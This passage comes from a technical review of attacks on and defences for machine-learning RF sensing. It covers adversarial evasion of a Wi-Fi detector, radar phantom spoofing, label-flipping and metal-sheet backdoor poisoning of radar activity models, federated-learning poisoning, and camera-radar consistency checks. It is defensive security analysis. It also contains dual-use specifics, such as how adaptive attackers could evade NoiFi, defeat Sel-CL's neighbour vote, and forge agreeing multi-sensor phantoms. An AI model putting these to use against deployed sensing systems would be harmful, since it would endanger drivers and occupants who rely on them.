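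But the attack left out the autoencoder. It minimised the score of δ, the perturbation that the attacker adds. NoiFi computes the score of η = x + δ − A(x + δ), the noise that the autoencoder extracts. Shahriar and colleagues argue that an attacker who controls the perturbation has no need to extract it. That would be true if the extraction were perfect, but an attacker can aim for the opposite. If δ looks enough like real movement, the autoencoder reproduces it as part of the clean recording, and almost nothing remains to be shuffled. The right objective for this attacker is

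L(f(x + δ), y) − w·α(x + δ − A(x + δ)).

NoiFi's autoencoder is an ordinary neural network, so an attacker can compute gradients through it. The adaptive attack settings in the paper's appendix include no term for the autoencoder. NoiFi's strength against an adaptive attacker is therefore unknown until somebody runs an attack that also targets the autoencoder.

The same weakness may be worse in a simpler version of NoiFi. Shahriar and colleagues replaced the autoencoder with filters that treat the fastest 2 per cent of variations as noise. The filters need no training and worked nearly as well in most tests. But if an attacker kept the perturbation smooth, almost none of it would fall in that band.

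The search may also have been weak. At each step it divided the gradient by its largest entry, so only that entry moved by the full step of 0.025. An entry whose gradient was always a hundredth as large would have moved only 0.025 in total over 100 steps, half of what the tightest budget allowed. The usual form of PGD moves every entry by the full step. A declining success rate could therefore mean that stealth really does make attacks harder, or that this search handled two goals badly. An attack with an unlimited budget would help to tell which.

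Shahriar and colleagues did not test gradient-free attacks, which work by querying the system. They considered these too slow for live Wi-Fi sensing, since Square took 242 milliseconds per input and HopSkipJump took 37 seconds, while PGD took 80 milliseconds for 25 steps. But at PGD's speed, the 100 steps of their own adaptive attack would take 320 milliseconds, longer than Square, even without the averaging. Speed also matters less if an attacker computes a universal perturbation days in advance. Gradient-free attacks, even slow ones, would have been a useful check on whether unhelpful gradients were protecting the detector.

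The adaptive results also cover only UT-HAR, and they give the attack's success rate and the detector's AUC separately. A defender needs to know what share of inputs fool the classifier without triggering the detector.

All of these attacks edited recorded data. Shahriar and colleagues mention an over-the-air attack by Li and others (2024) that alters Wi-Fi pilots to control the CSI the receiver measures. An autoencoder might treat such perturbations, or those from attacks that alter the transmitted waveform, differently from edited data. *The micro-Doppler Attack Against AI-based Human Activity Classification from Wireless Signals* (Loupa, 2025) describes two variants that change the waveform at different time scales. They distort the spectrogram, the record of movement speeds over time, and can reduce a neural network's accuracy to less than 10 per cent. Shuffling might reveal such a distortion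 if it reached η as noise, but NoiFi's tests included neither attack.

### Does the object move as it should?

NoiFi examines what is left after the autoencoder has removed the signal, so it has little to say about a forgery at full strength. An autoencoder that can reproduce a real fall should also reproduce a replayed one. Physical plausibility checks cover some of these cases, because they ask whether the measured object or channel could exist at all. (A perfect physical deepfake would pass every one of them.)

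A radar can measure how fast an object approaches from the phase change between chirps or from the change in the object's distance between successive frames. For a real object, the two speeds must agree. An Intel patent application by Ahmed, Gutierrez and colleagues (2021), *Range Doppler Consistency Check for Radar Ghost Target Detection*, describes an intrusion detection system based on this consistency, which uses the distances and speeds of detected objects to identify possible ghost targets.

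The check is more precise over longer intervals. If each distance reading has a typical error of 10 centimetres, the difference between two readings has an error of about 14 centimetres. That makes the calculated speed uncertain by 2.8 metres per second over a 50-millisecond interval, but by only 0.14 metres per second over a full second. A braking system can't always wait a full second, because a car travelling at 72 kilometres per hour covers 20 metres in that time.

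A careless forger who changes the delay slightly from one copy of the signal to the next, but doesn't adjust the phase to match, would fail this test. The phantom's distance would change at one speed while its Doppler reading showed another. Competent attackers, such as Komissarov and Wool, already make the two speeds agree. The mmSpoof reflector can do so too, but its typical speed error would be 0.27 metres per second for a phantom moving at 10 metres per second. A one-second check might detect an error of that size, but only if the error stayed in the same direction.

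Direction offers another check for radars with several receiving antennas. A single signal reaches neighbouring antennas with a regular phase difference, which gives its bearing. The mmSpoof phantom always lies on the bearing of the attacker's device, so it could not appear to move sideways while the attacker stays still. Other attackers may not have this limit. In *Angular Exploitation of FMCW Radars in Autonomous Driving*, Xiao, Zhou and Yan inject signals that place false objects at chosen angles and distances. In simulation, the average error was 0.45 metres in distance and 2.67 degrees in angle. At 20 metres, that angular error shifts the phantom 0.9 metres sideways, which is accurate enough to put it in a chosen lane. Ordean and Garcia had already reported phantoms at chosen angles with real hardware.

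### Ghosts without an attacker

Some harmless signals also look wrong and could fail a strict plausibility check. Indoors, part of a person's echo bounces off a wall and arrives late, so the radar reports a second person behind the wall. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Indoor mmWave Radar Ghost Suppression*, combine the tracks of several targets with a neural network that processes the radar's point cloud to remove such ghosts. Tracks help because the ghost's movement depends on the movement of the person who causes it.

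This is a defence against reflections, and its success wouldn't carry over to deliberate attacks. An attacker can make a phantom move independently of any real person, and a filter trained to remove echoes of real people might then keep the phantom as genuine. Natural ghosts matter mainly because they can cause false alarms in a spoofing detector, and tests run only in an open field or an empty laboratory would include hardly any of them.

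Some frequency-shifted echoes may be useful. Road signs and traffic lights could carry tags that send information to passing cars by modifying the radar's signal. Qian (2025) points out that such messages and spoofing look alike to the radar, since both add a frequency shift. The radar would lose the messages if it discarded every shifted echo, and would detect phantom objects if it treated those echoes as real reflections. Changing the chirp slope can show that an echo is shifted, but the radar would still need a way to distinguish a road sign's shift from an attacker's.

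### Could a room produce this channel?

A room limits the delays that can appear in Wi-Fi CSI, even though Wi-Fi has no beat frequency to compare with a Doppler speed. An inverse Fourier transform across the subcarriers converts the CSI into a profile of how much signal arrived at each delay. With subcarriers 312.5 kHz apart, the profile covers 3.2 microseconds. A reflection that travels 90 metres inside a house arrives after 300 nanoseconds, so nearly all of the real signal should lie in the first tenth of the profile once the receiver has corrected its timing.

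Malware that writes an unrelated value on every subcarrier spreads the energy of its changes over the entire profile, so about nine tenths of that energy falls at delays that no reflection in the house could have. At a budget of 10 dB, this stray energy would be about 9 per cent of the signal's energy. It would be easy to see if receiver noise were 25 dB below the signal, or 0.3 per cent of its energy. The sensor has to run the check while it still has the phases, and the check cannot detect changes that malware makes afterwards.

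The speed of body movement similarly limits how fast the signal can change. At 5 GHz, a body part moving at 5 metres per second can lengthen or shorten a reflected path by up to 10 metres per second, which produces a Doppler shift of about 170 Hz. A perturbation that jumps from one packet to the next at 1,000 packets a second creates shifts of up to 500 Hz. Shifts above the body's range would stand out, unless the receiver's own gain adjustments cause similar jumps. This check would catch Loupa's attack only if the altered spectrogram contained speeds that a body can't reach.

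Attackers can adapt to both checks by keeping their perturbations smooth. The physically constrained attacks of Gopalakrishnan and Hailes were already smooth, and a fair proportion of them still fooled the models. Smooth perturbations are also the kind an autoencoder is most likely to mistake for movement.

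## How can the training data and the training process be protected?

NoiFi's autoencoder learns what clean recordings look like from a small set that the defender trusts. The classifier it protects is trained on a much larger set, which may include recordings from strangers. If an attacker has corrupted that larger set, the classifier can misclassify genuine measurements, which contain nothing for a run-time detector to flag.

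An attacker with access to the training data can flip labels or plant a backdoor. When many devices train one model together, an attacker who controls a device can also send a harmful update without revealing the data behind it.

### Why radio datasets are exposed

Radio datasets are small. *One Snapshot is All You Need* (Huang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes comprehensive millimetre-wave datasets as scarce and inconsistently annotated. *Securing Contrastive mmWave-based Human Activity Recognition against Adversarial Label Flipping* (Singha, Bi and colleagues, 2024) reports training radar models on 6,300 recordings of hand movements. One person could record one per cent of that number, 63 gestures, in an afternoon.

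Wrong labels are also hard to spot in radar data. Anyone can spot a cat labelled "dog" in a picture, but Singha and colleagues point out that the radar heatmaps of a push and a pull mean little to a human reader.

Operators keep needing new data, because a model learns the room and the user's position along with the activity. Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Domain Multi-Person Human Activity Recognition via Near-Field Wi-Fi Sensing*, note that their kind of Wi-Fi model needs fine-tuning for new settings. Singha and colleagues' basic radar model scored 96.43 per cent in normal use but 59.83 per cent when ten users stood 45 or 60 degrees to one side. Operators usually address this by recording more data where the model is used, and each round of collection gives an attacker another chance to insert false data. The false data can come from the people who record and label it, from users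 and online platforms, or from a contractor who trains the model.

### Wrong labels on radar recordings

Singha and colleagues presented their study of label flipping at the WiSec security conference in May 2024. They recorded 25 volunteers making six hand movements: push, pull, slide left, slide right, and clockwise and anticlockwise turns. The training recordings came from four rooms, and the 2,250 test recordings came from a living room not used for training.

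They compared ordinary supervised learning with supervised contrastive learning, which turns each recording into 128 numbers, called an embedding. Training pulls embeddings with the same label together and pushes the others apart. For recording i, with embedding zᵢ, the loss is

Lᵢ = −(1/|P(i)|) Σ log[ exp(zᵢ·zₚ/θ) / Σ exp(zᵢ·zₐ/θ) ],

where the outer sum runs over P(i), the recordings p in the training batch with the same label as i. The inner sum runs over all other recordings a in the batch, and θ sets how sharply the loss separates them. A simple classifier then learns to read the finished embeddings. A wrong label does extra damage here because it creates many false pairs. A push with the label "pull" moves towards all the pulls in its batch and away from the other pushes.

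The study covers three attacks. The random attack changes a label to that of any other activity. The across-trajectory attack relabels a movement as one with a different path, such as a push as a slide. The inner-trajectory attack relabels a movement as one with the same path, such as a push as a pull, which makes the false label harder to notice. In the symmetric form of the last two attacks, equal numbers of labels change in both directions.

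| Training method | Correct labels | 20 per cent random flips | Heavier poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 96.43 per cent | About 70 per cent | Nearly unusable above 30 per cent symmetric flips |
| Supervised contrastive | 97.92 per cent | About 70 per cent | Nearly unusable above 30 per cent symmetric flips |
| Sel-CL | 98.78 per cent | Almost unchanged | Above 90 per cent with 40 per cent flips, in all three attacks |

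Random label flips did the most damage to the two undefended methods, followed by inner-trajectory flips. Contrastive learning was more accurate at first, but its accuracy collapsed faster. Adversarial training would not defend against these attacks, because it treats the labels as correct and would reinforce the wrong ones.

### Learning from confident labels first

Sel-CL, short for selective supervised contrastive learning, needs no trusted recordings. Singha and colleagues adapted it from earlier work on noisy labels. It looks for labels that agree with the labels of similar recordings:

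1. For the first few rounds, the model trains without labels, so that similar recordings get similar embeddings.
2. The software finds each recording's 250 nearest neighbours. The most common label among them becomes the recording's pseudo-label.
3. It then computes q, the share of the neighbours whose pseudo-label matches the recording's given label. The recording counts as confident if −log q is below a threshold, which the software sets separately for each activity to keep the selection balanced.
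4. Contrastive training with labels uses pairs of confident recordings with the same label, plus other very similar pairs with matching pseudo-labels. The remaining recordings contribute without their labels.
5. The model gets a new classifier, and the software fine-tunes the whole on the confident recordings.

Suppose 240 of a recording's neighbours have the pseudo-label "push" and ten have "pull". If the recording's own label is "push", q is 0.96 and the loss is 0.04. If somebody has changed it to "pull", q is 0.04 and the loss is 3.2, so the recording drops out of the confident set.

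The vote explains why Sel-CL stayed above 90 per cent accuracy under the random attack even with 80 per cent of the labels wrong, when the other methods were close to guessing. Random flips spread the wrong labels over five activities. Among 250 neighbours that are all really pushes, "push" would still be the most common label, with about 50 votes against about 40 for each wrong label. Sel-CL lost more accuracy when labels were flipped from one activity to a single other, which concentrates the wrong votes. With 40 per cent of pushes relabelled as pulls, the correct label would still win by 150 votes to 100.

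If an attacker relabelled 60 per cent of the pushes, the neighbours' vote would favour the wrong label. Singha and colleagues tested these attacks only up to 40 per cent. If all six activities are equally common, 60 per cent of the pushes is only 10 per cent of the dataset. An attacker could relabel fewer by choosing recordings that resemble each other, such as pushes from one position. In the middle of such a group, 126 flipped labels, or 2 per cent of the training set, are a majority of the 250 neighbours. Overall accuracy might hardly change, because the system would still recognise the other activities.

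The tests included no such attacker. Singha and colleagues describe their three attacks as basic forms, and none accounts for the neighbour vote. Sel-CL performed well against careless or indiscriminate mislabelling, but its strength against an adaptive attacker is unknown.

### A metal sheet as a trigger

Much the same team later planted a backdoor triggered by a sheet of aluminium (Bi, Singha and colleagues, *Physical Backdoor Attacks against mmWave-based Human Activity Recognition*, 2025). The attacker contributes training recordings of someone pushing while wearing the sheet, labelled "pull". Metal reflects radar strongly, so the sheet adds energy to the heatmap at the wearer's distance and angle, and the model learns to connect this reflection with pulling. Anyone wearing the sheet can then push and make the system report a pull. A reflector can also fool a model that hasn't been poisoned,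 but the attacker then has to find an existing weakness.

The sheets were 5 or 10 centimetres square, and the size made little difference. The team trained its model on recordings of three people in a hallway and carried out the attack in a classroom. The attack success rate was 84 per cent, or 82 per cent with the sheet under clothing, which radar passes through. The attacker used a substitute model and a radar simulator to choose the best place on the body for the sheet and which eight of a recording's 32 frames to poison. When the place and frames were not chosen this way, the rate was 48 per cent. The attack also passed off a push as a right swipe in more than 60 per cent of attempts and as an anticlockwise turn in more than 70 per cent, even though both gestures follow different paths from a push.

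Bi and colleagues call the attack stealthy because the poisoned models still classified 90 to 95 per cent of clean recordings correctly. Their clean model had scored 99.42 per cent. If the figures are comparable, errors rose from about one recording in 170 to between one in 20 and one in 10. An operator who knew how well a clean model should do would notice that increase.

The amount of poisoned data is less clear. The results use an "injection rate" of 0.4. If this means 40 per cent of the pushes, the attacker supplied about 7 per cent of the dataset. If it means 40 per cent of all recordings, the share is far more than the "small portion" in the paper's threat model. The paper also gives no results for a clean model tested on people wearing the sheet, so some of the successes may be ordinary mistakes caused by the metal or the unfamiliar classroom.

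Bi and colleagues proposed defences but did not test them. An operator could train a detector for reflectors, but it would have to ignore the phone in an honest user's pocket. Alternatively, the operator could add correctly labelled recordings of people wearing reflectors to the training data, so that the model learns to disregard the metal. To do this, the operator would need to guess the trigger's material and position fairly accurately.

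Sel-CL might also remove some of the poisoned recordings, because a push labelled "pull" has a different label from the pushes with similar embeddings. But if the sheet changes the embeddings enough, the poisoned recordings become each other's nearest neighbours, and their matching labels appear correct. Neither paper tests Sel-CL against the backdoor.

### Searching a finished model for a backdoor

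Image researchers have developed several defenses for a model that may contain a backdoor. Activation clustering compares the activations that all recordings with one label produce in a hidden layer. The model labels real pulls and triggered pushes as "pull" for different reasons, so their activations should form two clusters. Neural Cleanse reconstructs possible triggers by searching, for each label, for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign that label to other inputs. It flags a label if its pattern is unusually small. STRIP mixes an input with other inputs, which makes the prediction uncertain for a normal input but usually doesn't change it for an input with a strong trigger. Pruning removes neurons that are mostly inactive on clean inputs, in the hope that the backdoor depends on them.

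The closest measured tests are on related tasks. *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-Based Modulation Classification* (2026) attacks a modulation classifier, using the distortion from an overdriven amplifier as the trigger. *Dynamic Black-box Backdoor Attacks on IoT Sensory Data* (2025) uses non-radio sensor recordings of activity and gait. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) reports the pruning results for faces, speech and traffic signs.

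| Method | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | Radio modulation | Triggered signals closely resembled clean ones |
| Activation clustering | Activity sensors | No separate clusters |
| Neural Cleanse | Radio modulation | Did not expose the backdoor |
| STRIP | Radio modulation | Did not expose the backdoor |
| Pruning | Activity sensors | Attack success stayed at 98 per cent |
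| Pruning | Faces | Attack success fell from 99 to 0 per cent |
| Pruning | Speech | Attack success fell from 77 to 13 per cent |
| Pruning | Traffic signs | Attack success fell from 98 to 35 per cent |

Neural Cleanse failed on the radio signals because it looks for a fixed pattern that the attacker adds to the input. An overdriven amplifier clips the signal's peaks, so the distortion varies with the signal and no fixed pattern reproduces it. A reflector worn on the body would probably cause a similar problem, since its reflection moves across the heatmap as the wearer moves.

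In the two recent papers, the researchers who designed the attacks also tested the defences, and they had little reason to adapt them to the data. Their results suggest that defences from image recognition don't work against physical triggers without changes. Versions designed for radar might do better.

An attacker who expects pruning can evade it by placing the backdoor in neurons that clean inputs also use, as *Fine-Pruning* describes. The paper proposes pruning first and then fine-tuning the model on clean data, which can overwrite the backdoor in the shared neurons. Radio models often need fine-tuning on site anyway, and this might also weaken a backdoor, provided the new recordings are clean. How well it would work against a backdoor triggered by a worn reflector is an open question.

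### Many devices, one model

Federated learning trains a shared model without collecting anyone's recordings. A server sends the current model to the participating devices. Each device trains it further on its own data and returns the changed parameters, and the server combines these into the next version. This protects privacy, but the operator can't check the recordings or labels.

*SAFELOC* (Singampalli, Gufran and Pasricha, 2024) measured the danger for Wi-Fi localisation, in which a phone estimates its own position from the signal strength of nearby routers, rather than sensing people by their reflections. When the server simply averaged the updates, flipped labels made the mean error 3.5 times as large, and manipulated signal readings made it 6.5 times as large. A system that averages only selected parts of the model did better against manipulated readings, at 3.25 times, but slightly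 worse against flipped labels, at 3.9 times. The paper calls the manipulated readings a backdoor, but in this test they were adversarial perturbations generated with the fast gradient sign method, with no trigger that an attacker could use later.

Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that a few extreme updates can't dominate. Suppose four honest homes propose to change one parameter by 0.09, 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12, and a hostile device proposes 5.00. The mean is 1.08, about ten times the honest values, while the median is 0.11.

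The median works well here because the honest homes nearly agree, but in radio sensing they often won't. The same fall produces different reflections in a tiled bathroom and a furnished bedroom, routers contain different chips, and households with small children move differently from those without. Each device fits the model to its own surroundings. If the fifth home is honest but has an unusual layout, it might propose −0.40. The median of the five would then be 0.10, and the shared model would learn almost nothing from that home.

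Differences between homes also let attackers shift the median further. With three honest devices and two hostile ones, the median always stays within the range of the honest values. If the honest values are 0.09, 0.10 and 0.12, the attackers can raise the median to 0.12 at most. If they are −0.40, 0.10 and 0.50, the attackers can raise it to 0.50.

Other rules have the same problem. Krum uses only the update that deviates least from the majority, and Singampalli and colleagues object that this discards what the other devices have learned. They also warn that FEDCC, which groups similar updates and excludes those that look poisoned, may remove honest updates from unusual devices.

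SAFELOC instead gives each part of an update less influence the further that part departs from the current model. An autoencoder on every phone also checks the signal readings and cleans suspicious ones before the phone trains on them. Singampalli and colleagues report that, in the most favourable comparisons, SAFELOC's mean error was 5.9 times smaller than a competing system's and its worst-case error was 7.8 times smaller.

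The two parts of SAFELOC protect against different attackers. The autoencoder can help an honest phone that receives manipulated signals, but the owner of a hostile phone can switch it off and send any update. Only the server's weighting then protects the model. An attacker who knows how the weighting works could keep every update close to the current model and spread the damage over many rounds.

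Some designs share less between sites because rooms differ. According to *FedWiLoc* (2025), an earlier system called FedPos combines only the encoders, which extract features from the CSI, and leaves each site its own classifier. It reached a median error of about 42 centimetres, though on data from only 64 user positions. *FedAPA* (2025) adapts the aggregation to differing devices for crowd counting. These designs are meant to handle differences between honest sites and devices. Keeping classifiers local should also stop a hostile device from passing a corrupted classifier to other homes, but the device could still damage the shared encoder.

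### Where the recordings came from

A digital signature can show which sensor made a recording. The sensor signs the whole recording with a key in its hardware, and the training software rejects anything without a valid signature. This works only if the key stays secret and the sensor signs the data before other software can change it.

Signatures would have interfered with the backdoor attack of Bi and colleagues, who replaced eight frames of clean recordings with frames from a person wearing the reflector. A signature over all 32 frames would no longer match after the replacement. However, the attacker could instead wear the reflector for the entire gesture in front of a genuine radar. The signature would then be valid, and the attack might work even better, since its success rate rose with the number of poisoned frames.

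A valid signature on a recording is no evidence that its label is right. If the people who label recordings sign their labels too, the operator can remove everything from a contributor after finding a few false labels from that person. This assumes that a contributor can't register under several names. Finding the first false label still requires evidence other than the heatmap, such as a video of the recording session or the instructions the volunteer received.

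Federated systems can keep a record of models instead of recordings. In *A Trustworthy AIoT-enabled Localization System via Federated Learning and Blockchain* (2024), the participating devices replace the central server with a blockchain, a shared log that is hard to alter. The devices train, verify and combine the models. Verification assumes that enough devices are honest and that their own data are sufficient to judge a model. A device in an unusual room may reject a good update, and a device can't notice a backdoor if its data don't contain the trigger.

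A simpler defence is a trusted validation set, a group of recordings that the operator makes and labels itself and keeps away from contributors and contractors. Testing every new model on this set before release catches broad damage quickly. On 100 trusted recordings, the radar model trained with 20 per cent of its labels randomly flipped would make about 30 mistakes, while one trained on clean data would make three or four. Results for each activity are more useful than the overall score, because an attacker may have targeted only one activity.

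The validation set can't reveal a backdoor unless someone in the recordings happens to wear the trigger. The set also has to match the place where the model will be used. The radar model that scored 59.83 per cent at steep angles had learned from correct labels, but an operator who tested it only from the side might have suspected poisoning.

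## Can other sensors and receivers expose a false RF measurement?

Cross-modal verification checks a radio measurement against a sensor of another kind. A forged echo can fool a radar without changing what a camera records. If the radar reports a car where the camera shows empty road, at least one of them is wrong. This comparison can expose attacks that leave no trace in the radio data, such as a full-strength phantom or a well-made replay of a fall.

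Many cars already combine readings from several sensors, usually to improve accuracy. This fusion can hide an attack. Suppose the radar reports a car at 20 metres, with a typical error of 0.2 metres, and the camera puts it at 26 metres, with a typical error of 2 metres. Fusion usually weights each reading by one over the square of its typical error. The radar gets a weight of 25 and the camera 0.25, so the fused distance is 20.06 metres. If a forger had moved the radar reading from 26 metres to 20, the fused distance would almost match the forged one and would not show that the sensors disagreed by six metres. Verification keeps the readings separate and tests whether their errors can explain the gap.

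### From two readings to an alarm

The check takes four steps:

1. Align the readings in time and position. If a car approaches at 20 metres per second and the readings are 50 milliseconds apart, its distance changes by a metre in between. The software must also know how the sensors are mounted, because an error of one degree shifts an object 40 metres away by 0.7 metres.
2. Match the objects, so that a radar detection and a box in the camera image refer to the same car. A phantom close to a real car may get matched with it.
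3. Compare the difference between the readings, called the residual, with their combined uncertainty.
4. If the residual is too large, decide which sensor to distrust.

When the errors are independent, their squares add, so the score for the third step is

z = |d_R − d_C| / √(σ_R² + σ_C²),

where d_R and d_C are the distances from radar and camera and σ_R and σ_C are their typical errors. In the example, z = 6/2.01 = 2.99. A common rule raises an alarm above three standard deviations, so this test stays silent.

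The limit here is 6.03 metres, nearly all of it due to the camera's error. Making the radar ten times as precise would reduce the limit only to 6.00 metres, while making the camera twice as precise would reduce it to about 3.06. The weaker sensor's error therefore determines how far the attacker can shift an object's apparent position. The radar may be the weaker sensor for direction. If its bearing is good to 1 degree and the camera's to 0.1, the three-sigma limit is about 3 degrees, or about a metre sideways at a range of 20 metres.

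The attacker can't reliably use all of this room, because the camera's error varies. A shift of 6 metres would trigger the alarm in about half of the frames, and a shift of 3 metres in about 7 per cent. Averaging over 20 frames would cut the camera's error from 2 metres to 0.45 metres if the errors were independent, but they often aren't. A camera that estimates distance from apparent size may treat a small car as a normal-sized one farther away, and it will repeat that error in every frame.

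A lower threshold would catch smaller shifts, but even the three-sigma rule produces many false alarms. With normally distributed errors, it flags 0.27 per cent of unmanipulated pairs. A car that checks 20 objects ten times a second would get a false alarm about every two seconds, so it would have to wait for a disagreement to persist before acting on it.

### Which sensor is wrong?

The residual between the radar and camera measurements is the same whichever sensor is under attack, so it doesn't show which one is wrong. A fixed rule can choose which sensor to trust, but an attacker who knows the rule can plan around it.

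| Rule for accepting an object | To create a phantom, the attacker must fool | To hide a real object, the attacker must fool |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two sensors reports it | One sensor | Both sensors |
| Both sensors report it | Both sensors | One sensor |
| Two of three sensors report it | Two sensors | Two sensors |

Requiring the radar and camera to agree keeps a car from braking for a phantom obstacle, but it lets an attacker hide a pedestrian by fooling the camera alone. Adding a third sensor protects against both attacks, provided that one trick can't fool two of the sensors at once.

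Earlier measurements can also help expose a false one. If a car has been 26 metres away for two seconds and the radar suddenly puts it at 20, a radar error is more likely than a real jump. An attacker can avoid the jump by starting at the true distance and changing the false reading slowly. If the system predicts the next position from earlier fused estimates, the false readings will gradually shift the prediction too.

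### What happens when camera-radar fusion comes under attack

*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures how false data affects five existing fusion models, using nuScenes, a public set of recordings from real traffic. RADIANT and CRN detect objects, while RC-PDA, Cam&mmWave and DORN estimate the distance of everything in the image.

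The camera attacks were three kinds of ordinary blur, four kinds of motion blur and a distortion that imitates an extra lens in front of the camera. The motion blur has a physical basis, because earlier work disturbed a camera's stabiliser with sound. The three radar attacks changed the distances of the radar points, removed points or added false ones. Zhou and colleagues made all these attacks by editing recorded data, and they attacked only one sensor at a time.

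The table gives the change from each model's clean result, in mean average precision for the detectors (lower is worse) and mean absolute error for the distance models (higher is worse). Percentages are safer to compare than raw scores because the clean results differ between the camera and radar experiments.

| Model | Strongest vertical motion blur | Radar distances wrong by 200 per cent | 70 per cent of radar points removed | 50 per cent false radar points added |
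|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADIANT, precision | −25 per cent | −4 per cent | −3 per cent | −2 per cent |
| CRN, precision | −25 per cent | −8 per cent | −3 per cent | −7 per cent |
| RC-PDA, error | +116 and +175 per cent (two entries) | +21 per cent | +4 per cent | +2 per cent |
| Cam&mmWave, error | +412 per cent | +13 per cent | +3 per cent | +2 per cent |
| DORN, error | +333 per cent | +17 per cent | +2 per cent | +1 per cent |

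Moderate blur was nearly as harmful as the strongest blur. In Cam&mmWave, even the weakest setting of the same attack raised the error by 251 per cent. The smallest radar effects may be due to chance, since adding 10 per cent false points slightly improved the precision of both detectors.

The camera attacks may harm detection more than the table suggests. Zhou and colleagues altered images from only the front camera, one of six on each nuScenes car. Under most of the attacks, precision levelled off near 0.27 for RADIANT and 0.35 for CRN. That would make sense if the front view had become almost useless and the remaining precision came from the other five cameras.

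Radar attacks had little effect because the models rely heavily on the camera. These detectors typically propose objects from the image first, then keep only the radar points that fit one of the proposals. A false radar point on an empty road fits none, so the model drops it. The model then applies learned weights to the remaining points, giving doubtful ones less influence. The distance models use radar more directly, so they are more sensitive to false radar distances.

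This filtering is a crude form of cross-modal verification, but a model that ignores radar points without a matching shape in the image gains little from radar when the camera misses a pedestrian in the dark.

The low numbers also don't show how well these models would withstand a skilled radar attacker. The attacks corrupted set percentages of the point cloud without searching for the points that would do the most damage. A single phantom car, placed where and when it would be most dangerous, would barely change precision averaged over a whole dataset. An attacker who knows how the models work could put false points where the image already suggests an object, for example to change the apparent distance of a real car.

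### Proposals for a consistency check

Zhou and colleagues also propose a design that estimates each sensor's reliability and gives less weight to the doubtful one. It would compare the sensors' estimates of distance and of position on an overhead map, and check the radar's Doppler speed against movement in the image. A prediction from earlier frames could help identify the sensor at fault. They present these ideas as a direction for research and did not evaluate them.

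One of their formulas is a residual test much like the one above, but it adds the two errors directly instead of adding their squares. In the example with 20 and 26 metres, this lowers the score from 2.99 to 2.73, so at the same threshold an attacker can falsify the measurement slightly more without being detected. They don't specify what the threshold should be.

Shifting weight between sensors could also create a new weakness. Today's models resist radar attacks largely because they rely so little on radar. If the system relies more on radar whenever the camera looks unreliable, an attacker can blur the camera first and then forge an echo. The experiments never combined the two attacks, so they would not have revealed this weakness. A test of the proposed design should combine them.

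### When two false readings agree

A residual test fails if the attacker controls both readings and makes them match. Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, studied such an attack on a camera and a LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. The attacker projects an infrared pattern that the camera records as a car or pedestrian, and also injects a cluster of false LiDAR points at the same place.

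The attacker must know how the two sensors are positioned relative to each other to make the false points fall on the right pixels. Both forgeries must also arrive in the same processing cycle. The LiDAR in KITTI, the driving dataset that Khan and Hasan used, rotates ten times a second, and fusion systems typically synchronize its data with the camera's to within tens of milliseconds.

They simulated the result of such an attack without building the equipment. They used software to paste pictures of cars and pedestrians from other KITTI scenes into the images and add matching points to the LiDAR data, 20 to 40 metres ahead of the vehicle. An attack counted as a success if the perception system detected the false object with a confidence above 0.5. This happened in 342 of the 400 altered scenes (85.5 per cent). The success rate was 88 per cent for false cars, with an average confidence of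 0.75, and 83 per cent for false pedestrians, with an average confidence of 0.56.

It is unclear how much the agreement between the sensors contributed to the attack. PointPillars, the system's main network, was designed for LiDAR points, although Khan and Hasan describe a version that attaches camera features to each point. They didn't test the false points without the false picture. If the network had accepted the false points alone just as often, the camera would have added nothing to the attack or to the defence. They also don't report how often the network detects real objects at the same distances, which would show whether it detected the phantoms less often than real objects.

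The system also had no separate consistency check. A residual test would have found little discrepancy, because the simulation put both forgeries in exactly the same place. In a physical attack, any error in timing or aim would leave a gap between them, but its size won't be known until somebody builds the equipment.

The experiment did not include radar, so it did not measure how hard it would be to forge a matching radar echo. But the same reasoning applies to radar. An attacker who can forge a radar echo and a camera image of the same car will pass a test that compares their positions. Radar also measures speed directly, so the two forgeries would have to match in speed as well. For example, a car 20 metres away that approaches at 10 metres per second grows in the image at a rate of 50 per cent per second. The attacker would have to enlarge the projected picture at that rate and give the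 echo the corresponding Doppler shift, while keeping both in the right direction as the victim's car moves.

### Checking an obstacle against the scene

*PhyScout* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) compares the car's estimates of its surroundings with the raw camera image. It covers false positions from satellite navigation and motion sensors as well as false obstacles, and its list of threats includes forged radar echoes. Other detectors use data from only one sensor. For example, *That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) checks whether an object moves as its label suggests, and reports detecting 99 per cent of adaptive attacks at a 5 per cent false-alarm rate. *PhySense* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024) applies similar reasoning to camera images.

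PhyScout needs no neural network. It finds several distinctive points in each image, such as corners and edges, and follows them from frame to frame. From their movement it calculates where they are in space and predicts where they should appear next. Suppose the radar reports a car 15 metres ahead, but the road there is empty and the points in that part of the image belong to a kerb 60 metres away. If the vehicle moves forward one metre, a point at distance Z and 100 pixels from the centre of the image moves outwards to

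100 · Z/(Z − 1) pixels.

A point 15 metres away would move to 107.1 pixels, but the real point on the kerb moves only to 101.7. PhyScout assigns the claimed distance to the points, predicts their positions and measures the error, weighted by the expected noise. It raises an alarm for a false obstacle when the error exceeds 10. When an obstacle disappears from the car's list, PhyScout reverses the test. If the points still match their predicted positions, the object is probably still there.

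This geometry is least useful when the vehicle is stationary, such as at a traffic light, because there is no parallax. An attacker could also place a phantom in the same direction and at the same distance as a real surface, such as a bridge or a parked trailer. The image points would then move as expected, and a check on distance alone would not detect the phantom.

Xu and colleagues connected PhyScout to the driving program Apollo in a simulator and wrote false obstacles directly into Apollo's internal list instead of forging a sensor signal. They did not spoof a radar, but the result is relevant to radar because a false obstacle from a spoofed radar would end up in the same list. PhyScout detected the false obstacle in about 55 milliseconds. Apollo needed 208 milliseconds to turn false perception data into a driving command, which leaves time to intervene. PhyScout used about 8 per cent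 of the processor.

The error differed greatly between normal driving and attacks in the scenes used to set the thresholds, but five scenes with five repetitions each provide little data for estimating a false-alarm rate. The physical test was also small and used no radar. An indoor vehicle drove towards printed stop signs at one metre per second, and PhyScout detected every manipulated sign without a false alarm on the genuine ones.

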